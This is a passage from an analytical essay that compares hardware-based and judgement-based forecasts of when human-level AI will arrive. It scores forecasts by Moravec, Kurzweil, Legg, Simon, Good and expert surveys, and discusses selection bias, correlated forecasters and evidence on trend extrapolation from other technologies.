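Participants who predicted a panel's forecasts did about as well as those who predicted the truth, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not really a test of panels predicting each other, because the superforecasters were competing on accuracy, which tied their forecasts firmly to the facts. Two panels forecasting human-level AI could be scored only against each other's forecasts.

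The experiment also provides little evidence about spreads, which strongly affected the comparison between Legg and the survey. The people who aimed at the panel did slightly worse on a second measure than those who aimed at the truth. But that measure took five percentiles from each person and added up their squared distances from the result, which favours overconfidence. In the paper's example, someone forecasts temperatures of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, the result is 75, and the total is 1,125. If she had written 80 five times, the total would have been 125. The small difference between the groups may therefore reflect the width of their ranges more than the quality of their forecasts.

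Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. Forecasters may all settle on the answer a quick search turns up, collude with friends in the other group, or adjust for a bias they expect the others to have. They may also ignore what they alone know. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That assumes the information is public. An employee who has seen an AI company's unreleased model knows something the other team cannot find by searching.

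The most serious weakness of reciprocal scoring on long-range questions is that it doesn't penalize errors that both groups share. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters gave median dates for AGI only three years apart. If each group had been predicting the other's answer, both would have scored very well, and their scores would be the same whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060. Reciprocal scoring may still lead people to think harder about a new forecast, but we can't use it to judge whether Moravec or Simon had the better method.

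### Seven forecasts under three arrival dates

The table below gives log scores for seven forecasts under the three readings of the arrival date, taken as mid-2026, mid-2030 and mid-2060. It also gives the score if nothing has arrived by the end of 2026. For Moravec it uses 2033, the midpoint of the 2028 to 2038 window in his 1988 book. Simon's forecast is twenty years from 1965, as listed in *Timeline of AI timelines*. Good's is his 1970 forecast of 1993, give or take ten years, which corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.4 or 0.5 if ten years is one standard deviation.

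| Forecast | Probability left at end of 2026 | Score if not arrived | Score if 2026 | Score if 2030 | Score if 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, log-normal | 50% | −0.70 | −2.7 | −3.0 | −8.7 |
| Legg, interview | 54% | −0.62 | −3.3 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | 57% | −0.56 | −3.3 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Moravec, 2028–2038 | 64% | −0.45 | −3.7 | −3.8 | −5.0 |
| 2016 survey | 88% | −0.13 | −4.2 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
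| Good, 1993 | 1.2% | −4.5 | −6.6 | −7.0 | −10.4 |
| Simon, 1985 | 0.2% | −6.1 | −8.1 | −8.6 | −12.2 |

Scores are comparable within a column but not between columns, because the "not arrived" column uses probabilities and the others use densities.

Apart from Good and Simon, the order under 2026 or 2030 is almost exactly the reverse of the order under "not arrived". Legg's log-normal rises from fifth place to first, and the survey falls from first to fifth. Under 2060 the survey leads again, narrowly ahead of Moravec. His good score there depends heavily on the conversion rule. A spread of 0.4 on a 45-year wait puts 68% of his probability between 2018 and 2055, much vaguer than he seems to have intended. Halving the spread would lower his 2060 score from −5.0 to −6.4.

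Misreading his forecast would distort his score more. Taking 2010 as his date for AI, with the same spread, leaves 8% of his probability on future dates instead of 64%. Spreading the probability evenly across the mistaken "2010 to 2040" window leaves 43%, but gives him a score of minus infinity if AI arrives in 2060.

### How failed forecasts control an average

A reader might want to average these scores by method. The hardware group here contains Legg's log-normal, Moravec and Kurzweil, and the judgement group contains the survey, Good and Simon.

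| Average log score | Not arrived | 2026 | 2030 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware group | −0.57 | −3.2 | −3.4 | −6.5 |
| Judgement group | −3.5 | −6.3 | −6.6 | −9.2 |
| Judgement group without Good and Simon | −0.13 | −4.2 | −4.2 | −4.9 |

With all six forecasts included, the hardware group scores much better than the judgement group in every column. Without Good and Simon, the hardware group scores worse in the "not arrived" and 2060 columns and leads by less than one point in the others. Good and Simon account for 99% of the judgement group's loss in the "not arrived" column.

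Adding three surveys to the judgement group improves its average score from −3.5 to −1.9, but Good and Simon still account for 94% of the loss. AI Impacts gives the 10%, 50% and 90% dates from each survey. Linear interpolation between those dates gives an estimated probability of human-level AI by the end of 2026 of about 24% for people at the AGI-09 conference, 18% for a set of interviews from 2011 and 2012, and 9% for a 2011 conference survey.

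The scores for Simon and Good are very uncertain, because they depend on the far tail of a curve that the scorer chose. If Simon's σ is 0.8 instead of 0.4, he has 8% of his probability left and scores −2.5. If it is 0.2, he has less than a hundred-millionth left and scores −18.7. Good gave a range of "± 10 years" but did not say how much probability it covered. Using a normal distribution, he scores −8.0 if 10 years is one standard deviation and −18.3 if the range covers 90%. The historical record does not settle which reading is right, and the gap between these two scores is larger than any difference among the five forecasts that are still open.

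There are also good reasons to move Good to the hardware group and leave Simon out. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) says that Good's 1993 date rested partly on the availability of cheap, fast components and on the number of neurons in the brain. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. With both changes, the hardware group's averages become −1.5, −4.1, −4.3 and −7.4. The survey, now alone in the judgement group, scores better in three of the four columns.

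Averaging also gives a survey an advantage over three hardware forecasters who are scored separately. The survey's curve is an average of curves from many people who disagreed widely. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The log of an average is never lower than the average of the logs. If two people give an outcome probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, their separate scores average −4.6, but their combined forecast of about 5% scores −3.0.

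A fairer comparison averages the forecasters' probabilities within each group before taking the log. On that basis, the three hardware forecasters together gave 2.3 times as much probability as the survey to an arrival in 2030, while the survey gave 2.1 times as much as they did to one in 2060. Adding Good and Simon back to the survey's group raises the hardware group's ratio to 6.5 for 2030 and puts it ahead by a factor of 1.4 for 2060, so including them can still reverse the 2060 result. But however thin the tails the scorer gives those two forecasts, the average of the three can't fall below a third of the survey's probability.

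## How picking winners after the fact distorts the comparison

In the previous section, leaving two men out of an average changed which group did better under some arrival dates. Someone who chooses the forecasters after seeing which dates look good can get almost any answer. Defenders of hardware-based forecasting usually name Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, whose best-known dates fall around 2030. All three will look impressive if human-level AI arrives then, but people mention these three because their dates look good.

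The trio leaves out hardware-based forecasts that failed, including one of Moravec's own. In the 1970s he expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent computing power within about ten years. Good, who reasoned partly from neurons and cheap components, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2004 at the latest.

Picking winners after the fact also leaves out people who reached similar dates by other methods. AGI researchers' predictions since 2000, most of which are not known to rest on a brain-and-hardware calculation, have a median of 2033. In the same collection, AI Impacts gives a median of 2025 for all predictions made before 2000, though it warns that the early figures are noisy. Someone in 1999 who knew nothing about computers could have used the median of those earlier predictions and come within a few years of Legg's date.

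### How many winners luck produces

Suppose forecasters scatter their dates evenly over 60 years, independently of one another, and AI arrives well inside that period. A date counts as close if it falls within two years of arrival on either side, a window of four years. Each forecast then has a 4 in 60 chance of being close and a 56 in 60 chance of missing. For N forecasts:

chance that at least one is close = 1 − (56/60)ᴺ

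| Number of forecasts | Chance that at least one is close | Chance that at least three are close |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 75% | 15% |
| 40 | 94% | 50% |
| 95 | 99.9% | 96% |

Armstrong and Sotala's collection has 95 dated predictions, and about six of them should be close by luck alone. Anyone searching it afterwards would therefore almost certainly find three that came close. Luck would be a poor explanation if a critic had named three forecasters in advance and all three had come close.

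Real forecasters favour dates about twenty years ahead rather than spreading them evenly, so when many people make forecasts in the same period, their dates cluster about two decades later. Muehlhauser found that 23 of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. If those people followed the usual habit, many of their dates fall between 2026 and 2037, and if human-level AI arrived in those years, more forecasts would be right by luck than the formula predicts.

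A critic can also choose among several forecasts by the same person. Good gave four between 1959 and 1970, and Moravec's dates for AI itself include 2010, 2028 to 2038, and 2040. Even for a single statement, the date can depend on the coding rules. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* recoded the collection under different rules and got medians of 2030, 2033 and 2037. The averages differed much more, from 2046 under an updated version of Armstrong's rule to 2067 under either of the other two. One reason is that Armstrong took the midpoint of a range. This turned "within about 100 years" into 50 years but left "in about 100 years" at 100, although the people who said these things probably didn't mean dates half a century apart.

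### Bold forecasts that come true

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied a related mistake. They asked whether people who correctly predict an unusual event are better forecasters in general, and found that such a success may be a sign of poor judgement. Their evidence came from a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economic forecasters.

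*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes a study of survey predictions that about 50 economists made between July 2002 and July 2005. The study defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, and compared each economist's success at calling extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. Denrell told the *Harvard Business Review* that the analyst who called the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, was off by 41.5% on average across all forecasts, compared with 17.4% for the others (*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, 2013).

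One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first in the survey after predicting higher inflation than his colleagues. He had visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's explanation that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts. Suppose, for example, that inflation varies around its usual rate with a standard deviation of one point, and each forecaster sees a clue equal to the true deviation plus random noise of the same size. The best forecast is half the clue, because half the variation in the clues is noise. A careful forecaster who does this has a typical error of 0.7 points, while one who repeats the whole clue has a typical error of 1 point. Now suppose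 inflation comes in two points above normal. The careful forecaster had only a 16% chance of predicting inflation more than 1.5 points above normal, while the other had a 69% chance. The worse forecaster is therefore much more likely to get credit afterwards for predicting the rise.

A critic on the investment site Daily Speculations objected, fairly, that Denrell and Fang had used only three years of data. He also thought their result was partly automatic, since anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will have both more chances to call an extreme event and larger errors. The correlation between the two measures was 0.53, so one accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. This second objection is more or less what Denrell and Fang were arguing, though it means their result is about boldness and is weak evidence about other kinds of skill.

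Scoring people only after dramatic events can favour even a forecaster who is wrong on purpose. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. One made the best use of the available information, and the other added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts.

| Outcomes scored | Average error, best forecaster | Average error, biased forecaster |
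|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 2.51 |
| Highest 5% only | 1.35 | 1.16 |

One recommendation is to group cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened. For AI, this would mean finding everyone who said in, say, 2005 that some technology would transform the world by 2030, and then counting how many of those technologies arrived. Looking back only at the technologies that arrived favours anyone who always expects quick progress.

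Denrell and Fang's pattern fits Kurzweil, Moravec and Legg to different degrees. All three gave bold dates for human-level AI compared with the 2016 survey's 2061. Human-level AI is a single event, so their general accuracy has to be judged by their other predictions. Kurzweil fits the pattern, since volunteers judged half his predictions for 2019 false. Moravec doesn't fit it well, because he was too cautious about the price of computers, and Legg has published too few other forecasts to tell.

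### Why three similar dates are not three pieces of evidence

The agreement between Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg would be more impressive if they had worked separately. Kurzweil used Moravec's method with a larger estimate of the brain's computing power. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and his median has stayed within about two years of Kurzweil's 2029 ever since. All three also relied on computing continuing to get cheaper, so they would probably all have been wrong if that had stopped in 2005.

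Statisticians have a rough way to allow for this. If n forecasts have errors of similar size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is about as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent forecasts, or 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. Adding more forecasters of the same kind barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand are equivalent to no more than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for these three forecasters, and it can't be measured from one event. But it greatly affects how likely they all are to be close by luck. The chance is one in 3,375 if the forecasts are independent, but one in 15 if two of the forecasters copied the third.

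Selection also distorts the wider record. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from a close group of futurists who talked to one another on mailing lists in the 1990s. Researchers working with MIRI had collected the forecasts, and one of those futurists, Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. The 2011 and 2012 interviews mostly appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI created. Muehlhauser thought that people from a different social circle, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts.

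Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about more recent forecasts. They think the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute models, which they call independent. But the people making these forecasts read one another's work and saw the same new models come out, so their agreement should count for less than Sarma and colleagues suggest.

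### Choosing the forecasts before scoring them

A fair comparison needs rules that someone could have written without knowing which dates would look good. The following procedure would remove most of the room for choice:

1. Fix the list. Decide where to search, which years to cover, what counts as a forecast of human-level AI, and which forecast to use when a person made several.
2. Write a rule for sorting forecasts by method.
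3. Have two people apply the rule separately, using copies of the texts with the forecast dates removed.
4. Compare forecasts only with others made at about the same time.
5. Shuffle the method labels and see how often chance gives as large a gap.

The first step doesn't help with forecasts that nobody published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are published more often than late ones, one being that people tend to state views they think others don't hold. It estimates that this bias shifts the median by less than a decade. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes the recorded predictions too early by on the order of decades.

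These biases don't affect the two methods equally. Most hardware-based dates come from individuals who chose to publish them, while many judgement-based dates come from surveys that also asked people who would never have written about the subject. Some of the gap between the two methods' dates may therefore come from this difference in who made the forecasts.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI collection put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole collection. This would happen less than 2% of the time if early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones. But 42% of the people in Michie's survey expected AI to take more than 50 years, which suggests that researchers of that era were less optimistic overall than those six predictions. Armstrong's rule replaced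 a group of experts with its median member, so a survey of 67 people would count the same as one person's prediction.

For the third step, Armstrong and Sotala suggest hiding the author's name when judging predictions by non-experts or, where that is impossible, asking whether the argument would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Hiding the predicted date matters more here, because a coder who knows that a forecast was for 2029 and hopes hardware-based forecasts will do better has a reason to call it hardware-based. Neither precaution is perfect, since many coders would recognise Kurzweil's writing from a paragraph.

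Two coders also give a measure of how clear the rule is. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with the agreement expected from guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each call half of twelve forecasts hardware-based and they agree on ten, the observed agreement is 83%, the chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.67. The scorer should put the two disputed forecasts in a separate group or run the comparison with each coder's labels. A second coder would probably have noticed the misread spreadsheet column behind Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts.

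The fourth step is the hardest because the methods were popular at different times. Most of the early forecasts are based on judgement, while the three individual forecasts that Muehlhauser reports from 1971 to 1992 are all based on hardware. Comparing Simon's 1960 forecast with Legg's 2009 forecast partly measures what people learned about AI in those 49 years. Legg's forecast has also had much less time to be proved wrong.

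### Legg, Kurzweil and Good

Some forecasters used both methods, so the sorting rule has to cover them. Under a loose rule, a forecast could count as hardware-based if growing computing power was a main reason for its date. A strict rule could also require the forecaster to have calculated when computers would reach a stated requirement.

Legg meets the loose rule. On the podcast he said that growth in computing and data would make scalable algorithms more valuable, so people would be likely to find them. He said it should then become possible, in the 2020s, to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This describes what happened well, but he said it after ChatGPT had come out. In his 2009 post, he based the date on his sense of the research. Much of his optimism came from neuroscience, which later contributed little to language models. Coders should use the 2009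 text, since people tend to remember their old reasons as tidier than they were. Under the strict rule, that text makes him a judgement-based forecaster.

Kurzweil meets both rules, because he calculated a hardware date. But to get from that date to 2029, he judged how quickly neuroscience would supply the software. Armstrong and Sotala describe his method as a mixture of a trend, a causal model and an analogy between evolution and technology, supported mainly by Kurzweil's own expertise. They add that even someone who extrapolates computer speed has to judge that speed is what matters. A rule that also required a calculated software lag would leave almost nobody in the hardware group.

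Good's forecasts show why a coder should label each forecast rather than each person. Armstrong and Sotala put his 1962 forecast among those based simply on the predictor's feelings, but the loose rule might count his 1970 date as hardware-based. Sorting by name would put both forecasts in the same group.

### Shuffling the labels

The table below shows the latest dated forecast, among those discussed earlier, that each person or survey team had made by the end of 2016. Ranges are replaced by their midpoints, and the date for Michie's survey is an estimate of the median answer. The list is only an illustration, because it consists of forecasts that people already remember. Good's forecast is classed as judgement-based for now.

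| Forecast | Made | Date used | Error if AI arrives in 2030 | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 | 1980 | 50 years | Judgement | Judgement |
| Minsky | 1967 | 1994 | 36 | Judgement | Judgement |
| Good | 1970 | 1994 | 36 | Judgement | Judgement |
| Michie's survey | 1972 | 2014 | 16 | Judgement | Judgement |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | 2049 | 19 | Judgement | Judgement |
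| Vinge | 1993 | 2017 | 13 | Hardware | Judgement |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 2033 | 3 | Hardware | Hardware |
| Moravec | About 1999 | 2040 | 10 | Hardware | Hardware |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | 1 | Hardware | Hardware |
| Legg | 2011 | 2027 | 3 | Hardware | Judgement |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 2045 | 15 | Judgement | Judgement |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2061 | 31 | Judgement | Judgement |

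Under the loose rule, the five hardware forecasts miss by 6 years on average and the seven judgement forecasts by 29. There are 792 ways to label five of the twelve forecasts "hardware" and the other seven "judgement". If method is unrelated to accuracy, each labelling is equally likely. Only the actual one gives hardware a lead of 23 years, so the probability of getting such a lead by chance is 1 in 792, or about 0.1%.

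The strength of this result depends on one disputed label. If Good's forecast moves to the hardware group, the lead falls to 17 years, and 28 of the 924 possible ways to divide the forecasts give a lead at least that large. The probability therefore rises from 0.1% to 3%.

The ages of the forecasts are a bigger problem. The four oldest are all judgement-based, and the list has no hardware forecasts from the same period to compare them with. Without them, eight forecasts remain, made between 1985 and 2016. The next table shows which group has the smaller average error, by how much, and how often shuffling the labels would give that group at least as large a lead.

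| Sorting rule | AI arrives in 2026 | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (5 hardware, 3 judgement) | Hardware by 19 years (2%) | Hardware by 16 years (2%) | Judgement by 22 years (2%) |
| Strict (3 hardware, 5 judgement) | Hardware by 9 years (16%) | Hardware by 12 years (5%) | Judgement by 5 years (32%) |

Under the loose rule, either method can win by the widest margin the labels allow, depending on when AI arrives. All five hardware forecasters on this list named an earlier date than any of the three judgement-based sources, so the hardware group wins if AI comes early and loses if it comes late. The shuffle makes it unlikely that this difference in dates is an accident of labelling.

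Even the 2% makes the evidence look too strong, because shuffling treats the five hardware forecasts as separate pieces of evidence. If Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg count as one forecast, there are three forecasts of each kind and 20 ways to divide them, so the lowest probability the test can give is 5%. If all five count as one, there are only four ways, and the lowest probability is 25%.

A better list of the same size wouldn't help much. If six hardware forecasts were each paired with an independent judgement-based forecast from the same year, and the hardware forecast was closer in five of the six pairs, a result at least that favourable to hardware would occur by chance 11% of the time. If hardware forecasts were closer in three-quarters of the pairs, it would take 16 pairs, or 32 independent forecasts, to bring that probability down to 4%. The record probably doesn't contain that many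 independent forecasts, and they would all still concern one event.

### Credit for reasons given in advance

An accurate date from Moravec arguably owes less to luck than one from someone who gave no reasons, and so should count for more, because he published a method, explained each step and let critics attack it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their case studies that models do better than expert judgement, but they studied famous predictions, so fame had already partly determined which forecasts they compared.

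The reasons behind a forecast matter, as a rough calculation shows. If one forecaster in 20 has a sound method, that method might give a date within two years of the truth 30% of the time, while other forecasters are that close one time in 15. Among 95 forecasters, the five or so with a sound method would then produce one or two close dates, and the other 90 would produce about six. A close date alone therefore raises the probability that a forecaster had a sound method from 5% to 19%.

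Now suppose each forecaster also made a claim that people could check along the way, and that a sound method gets such claims right 80% of the time and an unsound one 20%. A forecaster whose date was close and whose claim was correct has a 49% chance of having used a sound method. If the claim failed, the chance is about 6%, hardly higher than it was before the date proved close.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts fell short by factors of hundreds, so even if he wins his 2029 bet, the win will be weak evidence for his method. Moravec did better, since computers reached his price targets on time or early. But he deserves only partial credit for this, because many people expected computers to keep getting cheaper. His riskier claim was that human-level programs would soon follow the hardware, and whether he was right about that still depends on when human-level AI arrives.

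To check whether a method's reasons contributed to a forecast's success, Armstrong and Sotala also suggest imagining that history had gone a little differently, in some way the method ignores, and asking whether the forecast would still have come true. They think Moore's law passes fairly well, since it seems to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe. Moravec's 1998 forecast passes less easily. Without graphics cards, which companies first developed largely for video games, the hardware he predicted would probably have arrived ten or more years later.

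## Trend extrapolation and expert judgement in other technologies

Human-level AI will arrive only once, so forecasts about it can't show which method usually works better. In energy, computing and other fields, thousands of forecasts have already reached their target dates. Trend extrapolation has mostly been more accurate than expert judgement in these fields, but the best evidence concerns prices, which move fairly smoothly.

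### Energy costs

The most direct comparison is of energy costs, because both methods forecast the same quantities. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past forecasts for six technologies with those of four simple models, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. Some of the models assumed that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Experts and models both gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time.

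The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Even if the six technologies were independent, the models would be closer on at least five by luck 11% of the time. The technologies were related, because policies and market changes affected the whole energy sector. The forecasts extended no more than ten years ahead, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, which warns against concluding that models usually do better.

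Both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall for five of the six technologies. The experts were also overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 are again generally narrower than the models'.

Later evidence also suggests that experts underestimate how fast technologies become cheaper. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together implied that batteries would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power became cheaper much faster than experts had predicted in 2015, and that a new panel in 2020 expected future costs to be about half what the 2015 panel had expected. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk being laughed at if they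 predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. But people study solar panels, wind turbines and batteries partly because they became cheap, so these examples favour forecasts of fast progress.

### Hundreds of technology forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 published forecasts covering a much wider range of technologies. They tested whether nine features, including the method, affected accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026),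 a larger version of the project checked 1,055 forecasts and also found quantitative methods more accurate.

A larger share of the events the experts predicted did eventually happen. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This seems to favour Moravec over Simon, since both expected human-level AI and the question is when it will come. But the experts and the trend forecasters predicted different events, so one group may have had easier ones.

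The follow-up study *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It counted a forecast as right if the date was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. By that rule, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 would be right if one passed at any time from 2020 to 2038. The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

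| Method | Forecasts checked | Right | Source of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | Three documents |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | One NASA report |
| Models | 109 | 38% | Five documents |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | Four documents |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 60 from a 1964 RAND report, one from a US intelligence report |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends were right three times as often as those based on expert opinion, but this result depends heavily on a few documents. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, whose forecasts were right 43% of the time. Forecasts in a NASA report on space were right 68% of the time, and those in a UN report on agriculture only 20%. The gap between the NASA and agriculture reports, which used the same method, is larger than the gap between trend and expert forecasts.

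The RAND experts also had harder questions because they were often predicting inventions, and their descriptions could be vague. They expected the military to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942. Another 1964 forecast in the collection was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. He found it hard to learn much from either study, partly because neither had a convincing estimate of how often a random guess would have been right.

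Mullins found almost no loss of accuracy at longer ranges. Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead were right 34% of the time, and those for more than twenty years ahead 36%. But the rule allowed an error of three years for an event ten years away and nine years for one 30 years away, so these results don't mean that people can date both equally precisely.

### Why computing looks easy to forecast

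In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each prediction on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45% of the predictions were right overall, compared with about 80% in computing and communication. The share across the other eight fields must therefore have been below 45%.

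Kahn and Wiener used judgement to make their list, so their success with computing is not evidence for trend extrapolation. It suggests that computing was easier to forecast than other fields, whatever the method. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not tell from their data why. A method that people use mainly for computing may therefore have a better record because the subject is easier to forecast.

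One of the four best-rated predictions on the whole list was "pervasive business use of computers". Businesses already used computers in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had to foresee that an existing machine would spread. That is a different problem from predicting when a computer will first do something that no computer can yet do. The worst failures outside computing included human hibernation, which would also have required a new ability.

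Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the forecasts to come true, which is about twice the 45% that did. He adds that nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good result.

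### How quickly trend forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the reliability of trend forecasts using cost records for 53 technologies. From various points in the past, they projected costs up to 20 years ahead by extending the average rate of change over the previous five years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

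Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shock. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to:

τ + τ² ÷ m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misestimating the drift. The drift error grows with every year of the forecast and matters more than the shocks once τ is larger than m. With five years of data, the sum is 10 at five years ahead and 100 at twenty, so the typical error, which is the square root of the sum, is about three times as large at twenty years as at five.

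The actual errors grew at about this rate but were larger than the simple model predicted, because unusually good or bad years tended to cluster. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this. Errors also shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16 years, the most they could test well. A forecaster should therefore be wary of extrapolating from a recent burst of progress, as Moravec partly did in 1998.

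Dividing the error in the logarithm of the price by the yearly rate of decline roughly converts it into years, which helps when forecasting an arrival date. The table applies Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula to three of their technologies, using all the available data for each. The errors are one standard deviation.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Error in a 20-year cost forecast | Equivalent error in the date |
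|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | Factor of 6 | 4 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | Factor of 18 | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | Factor of 3 | 12 years |

The forecasts for computer parts have larger errors in price but smaller errors in time, because prices fall so quickly that a large price error corresponds to a short error in time. A hardware forecaster who needs only the date at which computing will reach a known price can probably use a long, steady trend to predict it to within several years, even two decades ahead.

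These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, using the whole record to decide. Someone making a forecast halfway through would not have known which ones to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Experts also did badly on nuclear electricity, underestimating American costs by a factor of about three for decades.

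Trend forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines equipment that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. Reasonable models gave substantially different costs even with the same assumed rate of learning. The models differed, for example, in whether production in one country lowers costs in another. Kurzweil made this kind of choice when he fitted a curve that kept getting steeper.

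### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known comparison of expert forecasts with simple rules, mostly on politics and economics. A typical question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts as a group did not beat simple rules such as assuming no change or extending the recent trend.

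Tetlock's results are less useful for long-range forecasts than people often suppose. Muehlhauser (2019) notes that Tetlock's "long-term" questions usually covered three to five years, because few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from others' descriptions of Tetlock's book.

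Some of the longer forecasts can now be checked against what happened. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

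The nuclear forecasts were surprisingly good. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on 25-year forecasts. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Tetlock's team suspected that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

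This is the best evidence here that experts can foresee an event decades ahead, rather than just a change in some quantity. But the score measures only how well they ranked the countries. A forecaster who made every probability ten times too high would rank them in the same order and get the same score. For a single event such as human-level AI, there is nothing to rank, so the probability itself must be accurate.

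### From a price to an ability

A hardware-based forecast of human-level AI assumes first that the trend in computing prices will continue, and second that human-level AI will appear when computing reaches a certain price, perhaps after a delay. Farmer and Lafond's results support the first assumption well, and the energy studies suggest that extrapolating trends predicts prices better than expert judgement does, but these studies barely test the second assumption.

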